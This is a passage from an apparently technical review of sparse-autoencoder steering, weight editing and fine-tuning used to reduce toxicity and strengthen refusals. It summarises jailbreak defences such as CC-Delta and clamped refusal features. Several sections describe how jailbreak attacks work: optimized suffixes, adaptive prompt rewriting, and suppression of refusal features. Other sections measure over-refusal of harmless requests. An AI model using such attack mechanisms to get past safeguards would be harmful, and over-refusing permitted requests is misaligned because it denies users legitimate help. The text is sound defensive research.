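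The rest of the effect was spread over all the MLP neurons. If t is the toxicity direction and a′_i a neuron's activation after training, the MLPs' direct contribution along t changes by

Σ (a′_i − a_i)(u_i·t).

A neuron can lower this sum by firing less if its output points towards toxicity, or by firing more if it points away. Thousands of neurons that each contribute a little can together outweigh a few dozen conspicuous ones. "Bypassing" therefore oversimplifies how DPO works, although the toxic vectors do remain after training.

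These experiments were on DPO, and they don't carry over automatically to SFT, whose loss gives a different push. SFT follows the gradient of log π(y⁺|x), so it raises the probability of the clean continuation and lowers the toxic one only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1. The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β(1 − p)[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)],

where p is the sigmoid in the loss. Following it downhill pushes the toxic continuation down explicitly, and hardest for the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. This may be why DPO lowered toxicity more than SFT did with the same data.

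Harmful directions that remain in a model after detoxification matter if an attacker can use them. *REPO* (2026) reports that linear probes still detect such directions in models detoxified with DPO and similar methods, and that these models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts and to further training that brings the toxicity back. It proposes representation erasure-based preference optimization, which trains the model to give toxic continuations nearly the same internal representations as their harmless counterparts.

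By this standard, SAE steering is the most superficial method of all, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering. Steering protects only when the developer controls the computation, as in an online service. The Goyal study did not include attempts to jailbreak the steered models, so the case for steering over DPO rests on the ability to inspect and adjust it.

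### Editing toxicity out of the weights

ProFS, which Rheeya Uppaal and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the weights directly and needs no gradient training. It runs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and takes the difference between their activations at each layer. After removing a component that mostly reflects common words, it finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences. With these perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix P, it edits the output weights of the MLP:

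W′ = (I − PPᵀ)W.

After the edit, this MLP can no longer write anything along those directions. The attention modules and the unedited layers still can.

In the two-direction example, removing the insult direction again reduces the anatomy signal by 36%, but now permanently and in every text. A permanent edit therefore depends on clean directions even more than steering does. Goyal and colleagues got the best results from ProFS by editing layers 6 and up in GPT-2 and layers 12 and up in Gemma, but constant steering at high strength outperformed it on both models.

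Researchers also disagree about the goal. Erasure removes something an attacker could exploit, but Goyal and colleagues want a model to stop using toxic language without forgetting what it means. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of a swearword and why slurs cause harm. When steered per token at strengths 1 and 2, it still answered sensibly, though it censored or garbled some words. Moderators and teachers need answers like these. The researchers tested only a handful of prompts, read the answers themselves, and did not put the same questions to a model edited with ProFS.

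### Choosing attention heads by a causal criterion

All the methods so far act on the residual stream, the output word vectors or the weights as a whole. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention module. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 1,024 of them. An older method, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a probe on each head and steers the heads whose probes classify toxicity most accurately. But a head can carry information about toxicity without influencing what the model writes.

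The new criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature Z and a toxic output Y, it is the probability that Y would occur with Z present and would not occur with Z absent. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output z and from a summary c of the text's context, such as its topic and style, which a separate network extracts. For text i, let A_i be the head's contribution to the prediction and B_i the context's, both measured from their averages. The head's score is

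(1/2σ²) Σ (A_i² + 2A_iB_i) = (1/2σ²) Σ [(A_i + B_i)² − B_i²],

where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. The second form makes the score easier to interpret: it measures how much more the predicted toxicity varies between texts when the model uses the head as well as the context.

The score is still calculated from observed texts, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it fully identifies causes. Their better evidence comes from switching off the highest-ranked heads in Llama 3 8B and measuring the toxicity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a rise suggests damage to the model.

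| Heads switched off | Toxicity, causal ranking | Perplexity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.01 | 0.250 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.94 | 0.244 | 18.95 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.01 | 0.258 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.40 | 0.237 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.09 | 0.239 | 30.53 |

The heads selected by the causal ranking clearly matter more, and removing them does less damage. But removing 36 of them lowers toxicity by only 16%, so most of the toxicity does not depend on the selected heads.

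Steering the causal heads works better than removing them. On the first of three datasets, it lowered the toxicity of Llama 3 8B from 0.250 to 0.183, compared with 0.208 for ITI. It beat ITI in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, by at most 0.053. Two of the researchers also rated 60 continuations per method without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 24.0% toxic without steering, 20.3% with ITI and 18.4% with the causal heads, so the two methods differed by about one text in 60.

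Steering also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7% at the standard setting. Generation took twice as long. On the larger Vicuna-13B, the best of four settings lowered toxicity only from 0.213 to 0.204, so the gains on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters may not carry over to larger ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to disentangle toxicity by fine-tuning the selected heads to raise their causal score, which should concentrate toxicity in those heads. Steering 36 heads then lowered toxicity to 0.169, compared with 0.183 without the fine-tuning, at the same perplexity. But the fluency grade from a judge model fell from 1.74 to 1.40 out of 2, so the fine-tuning did not clearly improve the overall result.

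Another variant computes a new steering direction for each prompt from the most similar toxic and non-toxic pairs in a collection. This lowered toxicity to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. As a control, the researchers shuffled the non-toxic halves of the retrieved pairs, and the benefit disappeared. Under their printed formula, shuffling should have no effect, because the direction is an average over the pairs and does not depend on their order. The shuffled texts must have come from outside the retrieved set, or the code must have weighted the pairs unequally. Either way, the control does not establish that the benefit comes from matching each toxic text with its own paraphrase.

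### Minority dialects and mentions of identity

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Albert Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models got worse at predicting text, especially African-American English and text that mentions minority identities. Such models serve speakers of the dialect badly and avoid subjects that concern them. Wang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to distrust ordinary fine-tuning, but concede that their own method could also censor marginalized voices.

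The problem starts with the labels. As Hartmann and colleagues found, Perspective overrates the toxicity of African-American English and of identity terms. Suppose that 40% of the texts labelled toxic are in a certain dialect, against 10% of those labelled clean, and that insult and dialect have perpendicular directions a and d of length 1. If every toxic text contains one unit of insult and no clean text contains any, the difference between the two averages is

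a + (0.4 − 0.1)d = a + 0.3d.

Subtracting twice this vector moves every text 0.6 units away from the dialect, including texts without insults. DPO and SFT train the model on the same skewed examples, and it can learn the same association from them.

A dictionary could in principle avoid this problem. If it has separate features for insults and for the dialect, an engineer can subtract the insult feature and leave the dialect feature alone. Checking the features by hand also lets the engineer reject any that fire on the word "gay" or on a dialect's grammar, which isn't possible with a single difference vector. But a feature for slurs will also fire when members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves, and per-token steering would alter those sentences. Constant steering alters dialect text regardless of which features are active in it, and this is harmless only if the decoder columns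 for the insult and dialect features barely overlap.

Neither Goyal's nor Wang's team measured any of this. The questions about slurs come closest, but they test whether a model can explain offensive words in standard English, not whether it can understand or write a dialect. The seven benchmarks are also in standard English. Detoxify can't be used to detect the harm either, because it was trained on Jigsaw's data and may give a model a better score for avoiding the dialect.

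A direct test would be simple. Researchers could take matched sentences in African-American and standard English, set steering, DPO and SFT to the same reduction in toxicity, and compare how much each method raises the perplexity of the two sets:

excess harm = Δ log perplexity (dialect) − Δ log perplexity (standard).

The same comparison would work for sentences that differ only in the identity they mention. A smaller excess from feature steering than from DPO would be the first real evidence here that separating concepts protects the people whom detoxification tends to silence.

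## Strengthening refusals by steering features

To strengthen refusals, engineers amplify a feature, rather than suppressing one as they do when steering for detoxification. They hope the model will then decline harmful requests that its safety training missed. Researchers also have to measure how the method affects harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass any test that used only harmful requests.

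### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen refusals in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already gone through extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features, 32 active per token, on the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find candidates, they gave the model one plainly harmful request and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then amplified each candidate on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection that includes many harmful requests disguised as fiction or research. Feature 22373 increased refusals the most.

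Their steering rule, called clamping, holds a feature at a fixed strength c at every token. If f is the feature's natural strength and v its decoder column, and the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, the result is

x′ = x + (c − f)v.

In the main tests, c was 10 or 12. The researchers compared steering with a written instruction to consider safety before answering. In the table, XSTest is a set of short questions, many of which are safe but worded like dangerous ones (for example, how to kill a Python process). MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

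| | No steering | Written instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
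| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse nearly all harmful WildGuard prompts, but at strength 12 the model also refused two thirds of the safe ones and lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics. The written instruction was much less effective on WildGuard, but it did slightly better than steering against attacks that approach a harmful goal over several turns, and it barely reduced accuracy.

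The feature also did not help Phi-3 tell harmful prompts from safe ones. The refusal rates for harmful and safe WildGuard prompts differed by 52 percentage points without steering, 50 at strength 10, and 28 at strength 12. Steering with the runner-up, feature 20528, increased the difference to 60 points at strength 12, where Phi-3 refused 79.1% of harmful prompts and 19.5% of safe ones and scored 76.9% on GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues chose the more aggressive feature for their main experiments, so those results may understate what a more selective feature can do.

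Steering at low strengths reduced benchmark accuracy less. Clamping both features to 6 reduced the success rate of one automated attack, which appends an optimized string to the prompt, from 53.8% to 3.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell by seven points and GSM8K accuracy by one. However, the researchers had optimized the strings against the model without steering. Against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, clamping feature 22373 to 6 lowered the success rate only from 91.4% to 82.0%. Lowering it to 10.0% required a strength of 12, at which the model can no longer do much mathematics.

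### Why a refusal feature changes more than refusals

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the steered model did badly on exams because it refused to answer questions, and they found no refusals. The model attempted the questions and got them wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every subject area, including mathematics, where nothing should prompt a refusal.

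Part of the reason may be that clamping changes the activation by (c − f)v, so the change is largest on texts that have little to do with refusal, where the feature is naturally inactive. If c is 12, clamping adds 3 units along v on a harmful request where f is already 9, but 12 units on an algebra problem where f is 0.

The choice of layer may have added to the damage. The researchers steered after layer 6 because the SAE there had the lowest training loss, not because refusal is decided there. Weng and colleagues found that, after post-training, most of the MLPs' relative shift towards refusal comes from the last quarter of the layers. A change made after layer 6 passes through nearly all the model's later computation, including whatever the model uses for arithmetic, before it reaches those layers.

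The selection procedure also cannot establish that a "refusal feature" represents only refusal. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature mediates refusal if changing it reliably changes how often the model refuses, and they note that such a feature need not be monosemantic. Its decoder column may overlap with directions for caution, formality or a change of subject, in which case amplifying the feature amplifies those too.

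The experiment was repeated with a feature for Western philosophy to test whether the drop in benchmark accuracy was specific to refusal. Steering with this feature could reduce accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This makes a deep conflict between safety and ability inside the model unlikely. Holding any strong feature at a high value on every token seems to be harmful in itself.

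Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.65%. In the table, refusals of safe XSTest prompts also rose from 8.0% to 60.65%, the same figure as the GSM8K accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

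Dense steering has a similar problem when it is always on. *PatchBench* (2026) includes unconditional refusal steering as a control and reports high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worse performance on benign ones. The remedy O'Brien and colleagues recommend is to steer only when a classifier flags the prompt as suspicious.

Mei and Ma's probe on Gemma 3 4B flagged 76.7% of harmful prompts and 7.3% of harmless ones. Suppose a filter with those error rates switched on feature 22373 at strength 12, and that its errors were independent of the model's. By a rough calculation, the model would then refuse about 87% of harmful prompts and 11% of safe ones, a far better trade-off than the 96% and 68% of constant steering. But simply blocking every flagged prompt would stop about 90% of harmful prompts and 13% of safe ones, without an SAE. Under these assumptions, most of the benefit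 comes from the classifier, and steering only lets the model answer some of the safe prompts that the classifier wrongly flags.

### Choosing features by what an attack changes

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apple and ETH Zurich, introduced a different way to choose which features to steer, called context-conditioned delta steering (CC-Delta). It compares the same harmful request with and without the adversarial text that an attacker wraps around it. Because the words of the request are identical in both versions, any difference in their features must come from the surrounding text.

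For each pair i, the method averages the features over the tokens of the request, z when the request stands alone and z̃ when it sits inside the attack, and subtracts:

d⁽ⁱ⁾ = average of z − average of z̃.

The method discards features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the format of the attack. It then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each remaining feature shifts consistently in one direction across pairs. With about 131,000 features in the Llama dictionary, some 6,500 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance, so the method applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. It ranks the features that pass by the median shift divided by its standard deviation and keeps the top n.

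Steering then adds the average shift Δ of each chosen feature, multiplied by a strength α. Because the decoder is linear apart from its constant offset, this is the same as adding one fixed vector:

x′ = x + α Σ Δ_f v_f, summed over the chosen features.

An engineer can compute this vector once and then discard the SAE. In the researchers' measurements, running the SAE at every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector. The equation also means that CC-Delta is dense steering at inference time, so it adds the same vector to harmless prompts as to attacks.

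The researchers learned the shifts from 2,020 pairs covering five kinds of attack. They tested on held-out requests, using those five kinds of attack and seven others. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two automatic judges. The utility score averages MMLU, the instruction-following test IFEval, and a fluency grade. For the two steering methods, the table gives the safest setting that lowers none of these three measures by more than ten points. The other defences have no adjustable setting. Each cell shows safety, then utility.

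| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Dense steering | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| Written reminder | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |
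| Circuit breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |

Dense steering here uses the difference between the average activations on plain and attacked prompts, applied at the same layer. CC-Delta clearly beats it on Llama and Qwen, has a small lead on Gemma 2 2B, and ties with it on Gemma 2 9B. The advantage grows against an adaptive attack that keeps rewriting its prompt. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score under this attack from 17 to 67, while dense steering raised it to 18. On Gemma 2 9B, CC-Delta reached 34 and dense steering reached 22.

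Feature selection seems to explain this. A plain difference between attacked and ordinary prompts contains everything the attack changed, including role-play, length and layout, so steering along it disturbs all of these. When Assogba and colleagues removed both word matching and the statistical filter, the sparse method also had high safety but low utility. Word matching did not help dense steering. With it, safety stopped improving as steering strength increased.

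In the rest of the table, some methods that don't use the dictionary did better than CC-Delta. On Llama, a written reminder to behave responsibly gave more safety than CC-Delta without reducing utility. On Qwen, latent adversarial training, a form of fine-tuning, beat CC-Delta on both scores. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to the incoming prompts, raised safety to between 79 and 84 on all four models, more than CC-Delta achieved within the ten-point limit. That comparison doesn't count any harmless requests the filter would block. Under the adaptive attack, the filter scored only 36 to 39, and CC-Delta did better on three of the four models if allowed to lose up to 25 points.

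CC-Delta mainly weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. On Llama, the setting in the table lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 77.7 but hardly changed MMLU. As safety rose, compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous (measured on more than 16,000 OR-Bench prompts) fell more slowly than IFEval or fluency. With no limit on the losses, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on every model, but fluency fell to zero on Llama and Gemma 2 9B.

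### Features that work but are hard to read

O'Brien and colleagues steered with one feature, or at most two. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) got the best results with about ten refusal features, because steering with fewer was unstable and adding more introduced noise. CC-Delta often needs tens or hundreds of features. Using many features weakens a main argument for using a dictionary, which is that a person can check what the intervention does.

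Assogba and colleagues examined the top 25 features for Llama. The first responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant to refusals. The second shows no recognizable pattern. The third responds to stories about musicians, though many of the passages mention dangerous behaviour or other sensitive topics, and the fourth has a catalogue description about healthy drinks. An engineer selecting features by their descriptions would have rejected most of these. The researchers conclude that it remains difficult to explain the model's behaviour by interpreting individual features.

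All 25 features were weaker when the harmful request was inside an attack, and only six were active there at all on the training prompts. Attacks on this model thus seem to work largely by suppressing features that the request would normally activate. CC-Delta turns these features back up. For example, the free-speech feature averaged 11.9 on plain harmful requests and 2.7 inside attacks, so steering at α = 1 adds 9.2 and restores the normal value.

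Across 13 public SAEs for the Gemma models, neither of the usual quality measures, sparsity and reconstruction error, consistently predicted how well CC-Delta would trade off safety against utility.

### Steering several attributes at once

Developers usually want to adjust more than refusal. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B for safety, fairness and truthfulness, separately and in combination. Their method encodes activations with an SAE, changes only the features relevant to the chosen attribute, and decodes the result. They report that this gave better control than dense steering and preserved text quality.

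Some arithmetic shows why features might help with combinations. Suppose that the dense vectors for safety, fairness and truthfulness are s + 0.5u, r + 0.5u and t + 0.5u, where u is a cautious tone common to the examples behind all three. Adding them gives

s + r + t + 1.5u,

so the model becomes three times as cautious in tone as any single vector would make it. If the dictionary has a separate feature for u, the engineer can leave it out or count it once. The benefit depends on the dictionary having separated u from the rest, and O'Brien's results on Phi-3 are a warning that it may not have.

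### Comparing methods on equal terms

A weak intervention nearly always looks gentler than a strong one, which makes many comparisons between sparse and dense steering hard to trust. In July 2026, Luo, Liang and Xuan proposed rules for a fair comparison in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026). One comparison fixes the effect on the model's behaviour and measures the cost. Another fixes the size of the change at each token,

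‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖,

and measures both effect and cost. Both methods should act at the same layer, because a total change of 0.3 spread evenly over 30 layers is only 0.01 at each, while an SAE applies all of it in one place.

Luo and colleagues compared only steering strengths at which nearly all outputs remained coherent. They detected incoherent text by its length, variety of words, proportion of characters that were letters, and repeated phrases.

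An experiment on Gemma 2 9B compared amplifying a set of SAE features with adding a dense refusal direction. The features chosen had the decoder columns closest to the dense direction, so both methods had the same target. Without steering, the model complied with 90.8% of the harmful test prompts and scored 70.0% on GSM8K and 69.2% on MMLU.

| Size of change | Harmful compliance, dense | Harmful compliance, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE | MMLU, dense | MMLU, SAE |
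|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| 0.42 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 67.7% | 13.5% | 67.8% | 48.5% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 4.1% | 67.7% | 42.4% |

For changes of equal size, steering with SAE features suppressed harmful answers more than dense steering did, but it destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The comparison is clearer when both methods have a similar effect on harmful compliance. SAE features reduced it to 17.3% with a change of size 0.24, and dense steering reduced it to 18.1% with a change of size 0.42. At these settings, the model still solved 67.7% of the mathematics problems with dense steering, compared with 51.3% with SAE features. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does, since the larger change did less.

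Luo and colleagues did not state whether the dense addition acted only at the SAE's layer in this test, so the test may not meet their own rule. It also covers only one model, the one on which CC-Delta and dense steering tied within the ten-point limit, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The studies also used different features, since Luo's resemble a dense refusal direction and CC-Delta's are the ones that attacks suppress. The results fit the view that a dictionary is useful for finding a better direction than the plain difference of averages, and that amplifying features which merely approximate the dense direction has drawbacks and no benefit.

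### Fine-tuning on refusals

The refusals a model learns from supervised fine-tuning depend on the training examples. Even when the training set includes harmless requests with helpful answers, the model may learn an easy way of telling them from harmful ones. If "kill" appears only in the harmful examples, refusing whenever the word appears fits the data perfectly. Developers therefore need examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and SAE features can help them find or write these.

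The 250 safe prompts in XSTest measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and its unsafe prompts test whether the model still refuses harmful ones. The unsteered Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6% of the safe prompts, so its safety training had already taught it some over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models fine-tuned for safety over-refuse especially in defensive security work, such as hardening a system or analysing malware. Steering can also counter over-refusal, and *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, used SAE features for this purpose.

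Refusal rates on XSTest are hard to compare across papers because the papers identify refusals differently. O'Brien and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers and counted partial refusals as refusals, while *Beyond Shallow Alignment* searches the answers for stock phrases. The choice of benchmark can also affect which method appears to over-refuse more. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the written instruction caused more refusals of safe prompts than steering did on XSTest, but fewer on WildGuard.

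The closest thing to a direct contest between steering and training on refusals comes from Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one copy to refuse and the other to comply, and added a multiple of the difference between them to the original weights:

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻).

Subtracting cancels whatever both copies learned, such as familiarity with the prompts. The researchers trained less than 5% of the weights, which they chose by measuring which MLP channels most affected whether the model refused.

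The experiments covered six models and five kinds of harm, with all methods tuned to refuse similar shares of harmful prompts. The results for crime on two of the models are typical of how feature steering differs from dense steering.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused | Gemma 3 4B, harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 1.4% |
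| Dense steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Conditional dense steering | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
| Restricted weight edit | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

Constant steering was again indiscriminate. On Llama, steering only on flagged prompts was as selective as editing the weights, but on Gemma it was much less selective. Choosing carefully which weights to edit also mattered. Without this, the same kind of edit led Llama to refuse 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones.

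The weight edit had a tuning advantage because Kasliwal and colleagues chose its strength under a cap on refusals of harmless prompts, but describe no such cap for the steering methods. On health and legal questions, where the line between harmful and harmless is blurred, the edit sometimes refused few harmful prompts, only 14.2% on one model. Their baselines also include plain fine-tuning on refusals, but none of the methods they tested uses SAE features.

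Assogba and colleagues compared SAE steering with fine-tuning on the same models, but both fine-tuning methods were specialized defences. Latent adversarial training trains the model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. Circuit breakers train the model to scramble its own representations of harmful content. Both methods also used about twice as much training data as CC-Delta. None of these studies compares refusal steering with SAE features to ordinary SFT on refusals, using the same starting model, the same harmful prompts and an equal rate of harmful answers. Claims that one is better than the other therefore rely on comparisons between different models and tests.

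The resources each method needs are easier to compare. SFT requires example answers and a training run, after which the model runs as fast as before. Steering needs no weight training, but it needs an SAE. If no public one exists, someone has to train it, which took O'Brien's team about a week on one graphics processor. Kasliwal and colleagues object that steering also adds computation and complexity to every answer. Adding a constant vector takes very little computation, though, and CC-Delta does it in less than 0.08 milliseconds per token. An engineer could also build the vector into the model as a constant offset at the steered layer, which would make it a weight edit.

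A developer can switch steering off or change its strength for each request, for instance to give a security team fewer refusals than the public gets. LoRA fine-tuning also allows this if the developer keeps the added matrices separate from the original weights. The developer can then leave the matrices out, which is why some researchers put safety in a detachable adapter, or multiply BA by a number between 0 and 1 to apply only part of the update. Ordinary SFT lacks this control once the new weights have replaced the old ones. Since LoRA offers it too, being able to switch refusals off is not a reason to choose sparse features in particular.

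## Using features to classify toxicity and build safety training data

Features can also improve safety without steering. An engineer can use them to classify texts or to choose examples for the next round of fine-tuning. The Qwen Team tried both in *Qwen-Scope*, and experiments by other groups help check the results.

### A toxicity filter made of a few features

The team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages from a public toxicity corpus. It used 4,000 texts per language to find toxic features and 1,000 to test them, and half of each set was toxic. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

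A feature counts as firing on a text if it is active on at least one token. For every feature f at every layer, the team calculated

Δ_f = share of toxic texts on which f fires − share of clean texts on which f fires,

and kept the one, two, five or ten features with the largest differences. The classifier is then a single rule: a text is toxic if any of the kept features fires anywhere in it. Nobody has to fit weights or read the features' descriptions first, and an engineer can trace each alarm to a feature, a layer and a token.

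In English, the best version reached an F1 above 0.90 on both models. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of toxic texts caught:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a feature fires on 90% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones. Then Δ is 0.8, and on a half-toxic test set, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. F1 also depends on how common toxicity is. If only 7% of the texts were toxic, the same feature would have a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.56.

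Keeping more than a few features hardly helped. One likely reason is that each new feature adds false alarms. Ten features that each fire independently on 3% of clean texts would together flag 26% of them. The search also ranks features one at a time, so it may pick ten that detect the same insults.

A probe trained on the same features could give small weights to the weaker ones and a negative weight to a feature for quotation, which would lower the score when someone quotes abuse to oppose it. Under the Qwen rule, no feature can reverse a flag triggered by another, so the filter is likely to repeat the false positives on quoted hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues list for Perspective.

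### The choice of layer and the number of labels

The best layers were in a narrow band between the middle and the end of the network. Picking the best of 28 or 36 layers by its test score slightly overstates the result, but the Qwen Team also found that they could choose a layer without the test set by taking the one whose single best feature had the largest Δ in the search data. This layer was usually the best at test time or close to it. In languages where no layer had a strong feature, combining the best features of several layers often helped.

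The filter also needs few labels. With a tenth of the search data, it kept about 99% of its F1, averaged over the 13 languages. A small sample is enough to identify a strong feature because, with 200 toxic and 200 clean texts, a Δ of 0.8 has a standard error of only 0.03. The team presents the low label requirement as a reason to use features instead of training another classifier, but they trained no classifier on the same small sample. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for features when labels were scarce.

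### Features found in English, used in other languages

Features that responded only to English swearwords would not detect toxicity in other languages, so the Qwen Team searched for toxic features in each language separately and compared the ten best. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both, so two sets of ten with five features in common score 5/15, or 0.33. European languages shared the most features and distant languages far fewer, and the overlap was largest in the middle layers.

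The team then applied the English features to the other languages without a new search. They worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. The features transferred better and more evenly in the larger model. Since a new search needs so few labels, it is probably worth repeating in each language.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) had measured how much performance drops when a classifier is transferred between languages, using the same corpus and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They converted each SAE feature to a single yes-or-no value per text and trained a logistic classifier on all of them. In English, the classifier reached an F1 of over 0.99. When they trained it on English and tested it on Spanish, Russian or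 German, F1 was 15% to 20% lower than when they trained it on the test language. Translating the texts into English first did no better than training in the original language.

*Qwen-Scope* does not compare the rule with a probe on the same activations, so its F1 does not show that features helped. The closest evidence comes from Gallifant and colleagues, who varied the amount of training data. Classifiers on all features scored between 0.85 and 0.90, probes on raw activations between 0.80 and 0.85, and classifiers on a short list of 10 to 50 features between 0.75 and 0.80. The Qwen filter also uses a short list, and short lists did worse than probes in this test. The ranking was different in another comparison, across layers and language pairs, where short lists had a higher average F1 than the full set of features.

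The probe in these tests also used only the last token, while the feature classifiers used every token. This kind of advantage mostly disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues gave probes every token too.

### Finding what the safety data leaves out

Developers usually look for gaps in their safety examples by listing topics, but the Qwen Team looked for features that the existing examples never activate. The measurements in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* suggest that fine-tuning mainly connects refusal to concepts the model already has. If so, a concept that appears in no safety example may never be connected to refusal.

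The team started from a sample of WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some direct and some disguised as jailbreaks. They ran it through an SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. A judge model read a description of each feature and gave it a score s_f between 0 and 1 for its relevance to safety training. With a cutoff τ, the targets are

T = {f : s_f ≥ τ},

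and the targets that fire on no example in the sample come first.

For each target feature, a language model turned the feature's description into a direct request, then rewrote that request in the style of a jailbreak. Another model wrote a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful reply otherwise. The team then ran each request through the SAE and discarded those that did not activate the target feature. This check matters because a request can match an incorrect description without activating the feature.

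Coverage is the share of targets that fire on at least one example in the finished set. The feature-driven examples reached 99.74% coverage. An equal number of synthetic safety examples written without targets left a substantial share of the targets uncovered, and adding more ordinary WildJailbreak examples raised coverage only slowly.

The feature-driven set was almost certain to score well on coverage, because the Qwen Team wrote its examples for these features and kept only those that activated them. Coverage also counts a feature after a single activation, however weak. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method the Qwen Team built on, shows how much this threshold matters. Its synthetic toxicity data covered 81.8% of the missing features when any activation counted, but only 40.7% when the activation strength had to exceed 2. The examples' effect on a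 model is a better test than coverage.

### Fewer needless refusals, but no fewer harmful answers

The Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 50,000 general instructions plus different amounts of safety data and tested it on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's test set. In the table, "ordinary" examples come from WildJailbreak.

| Safety examples added | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
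|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
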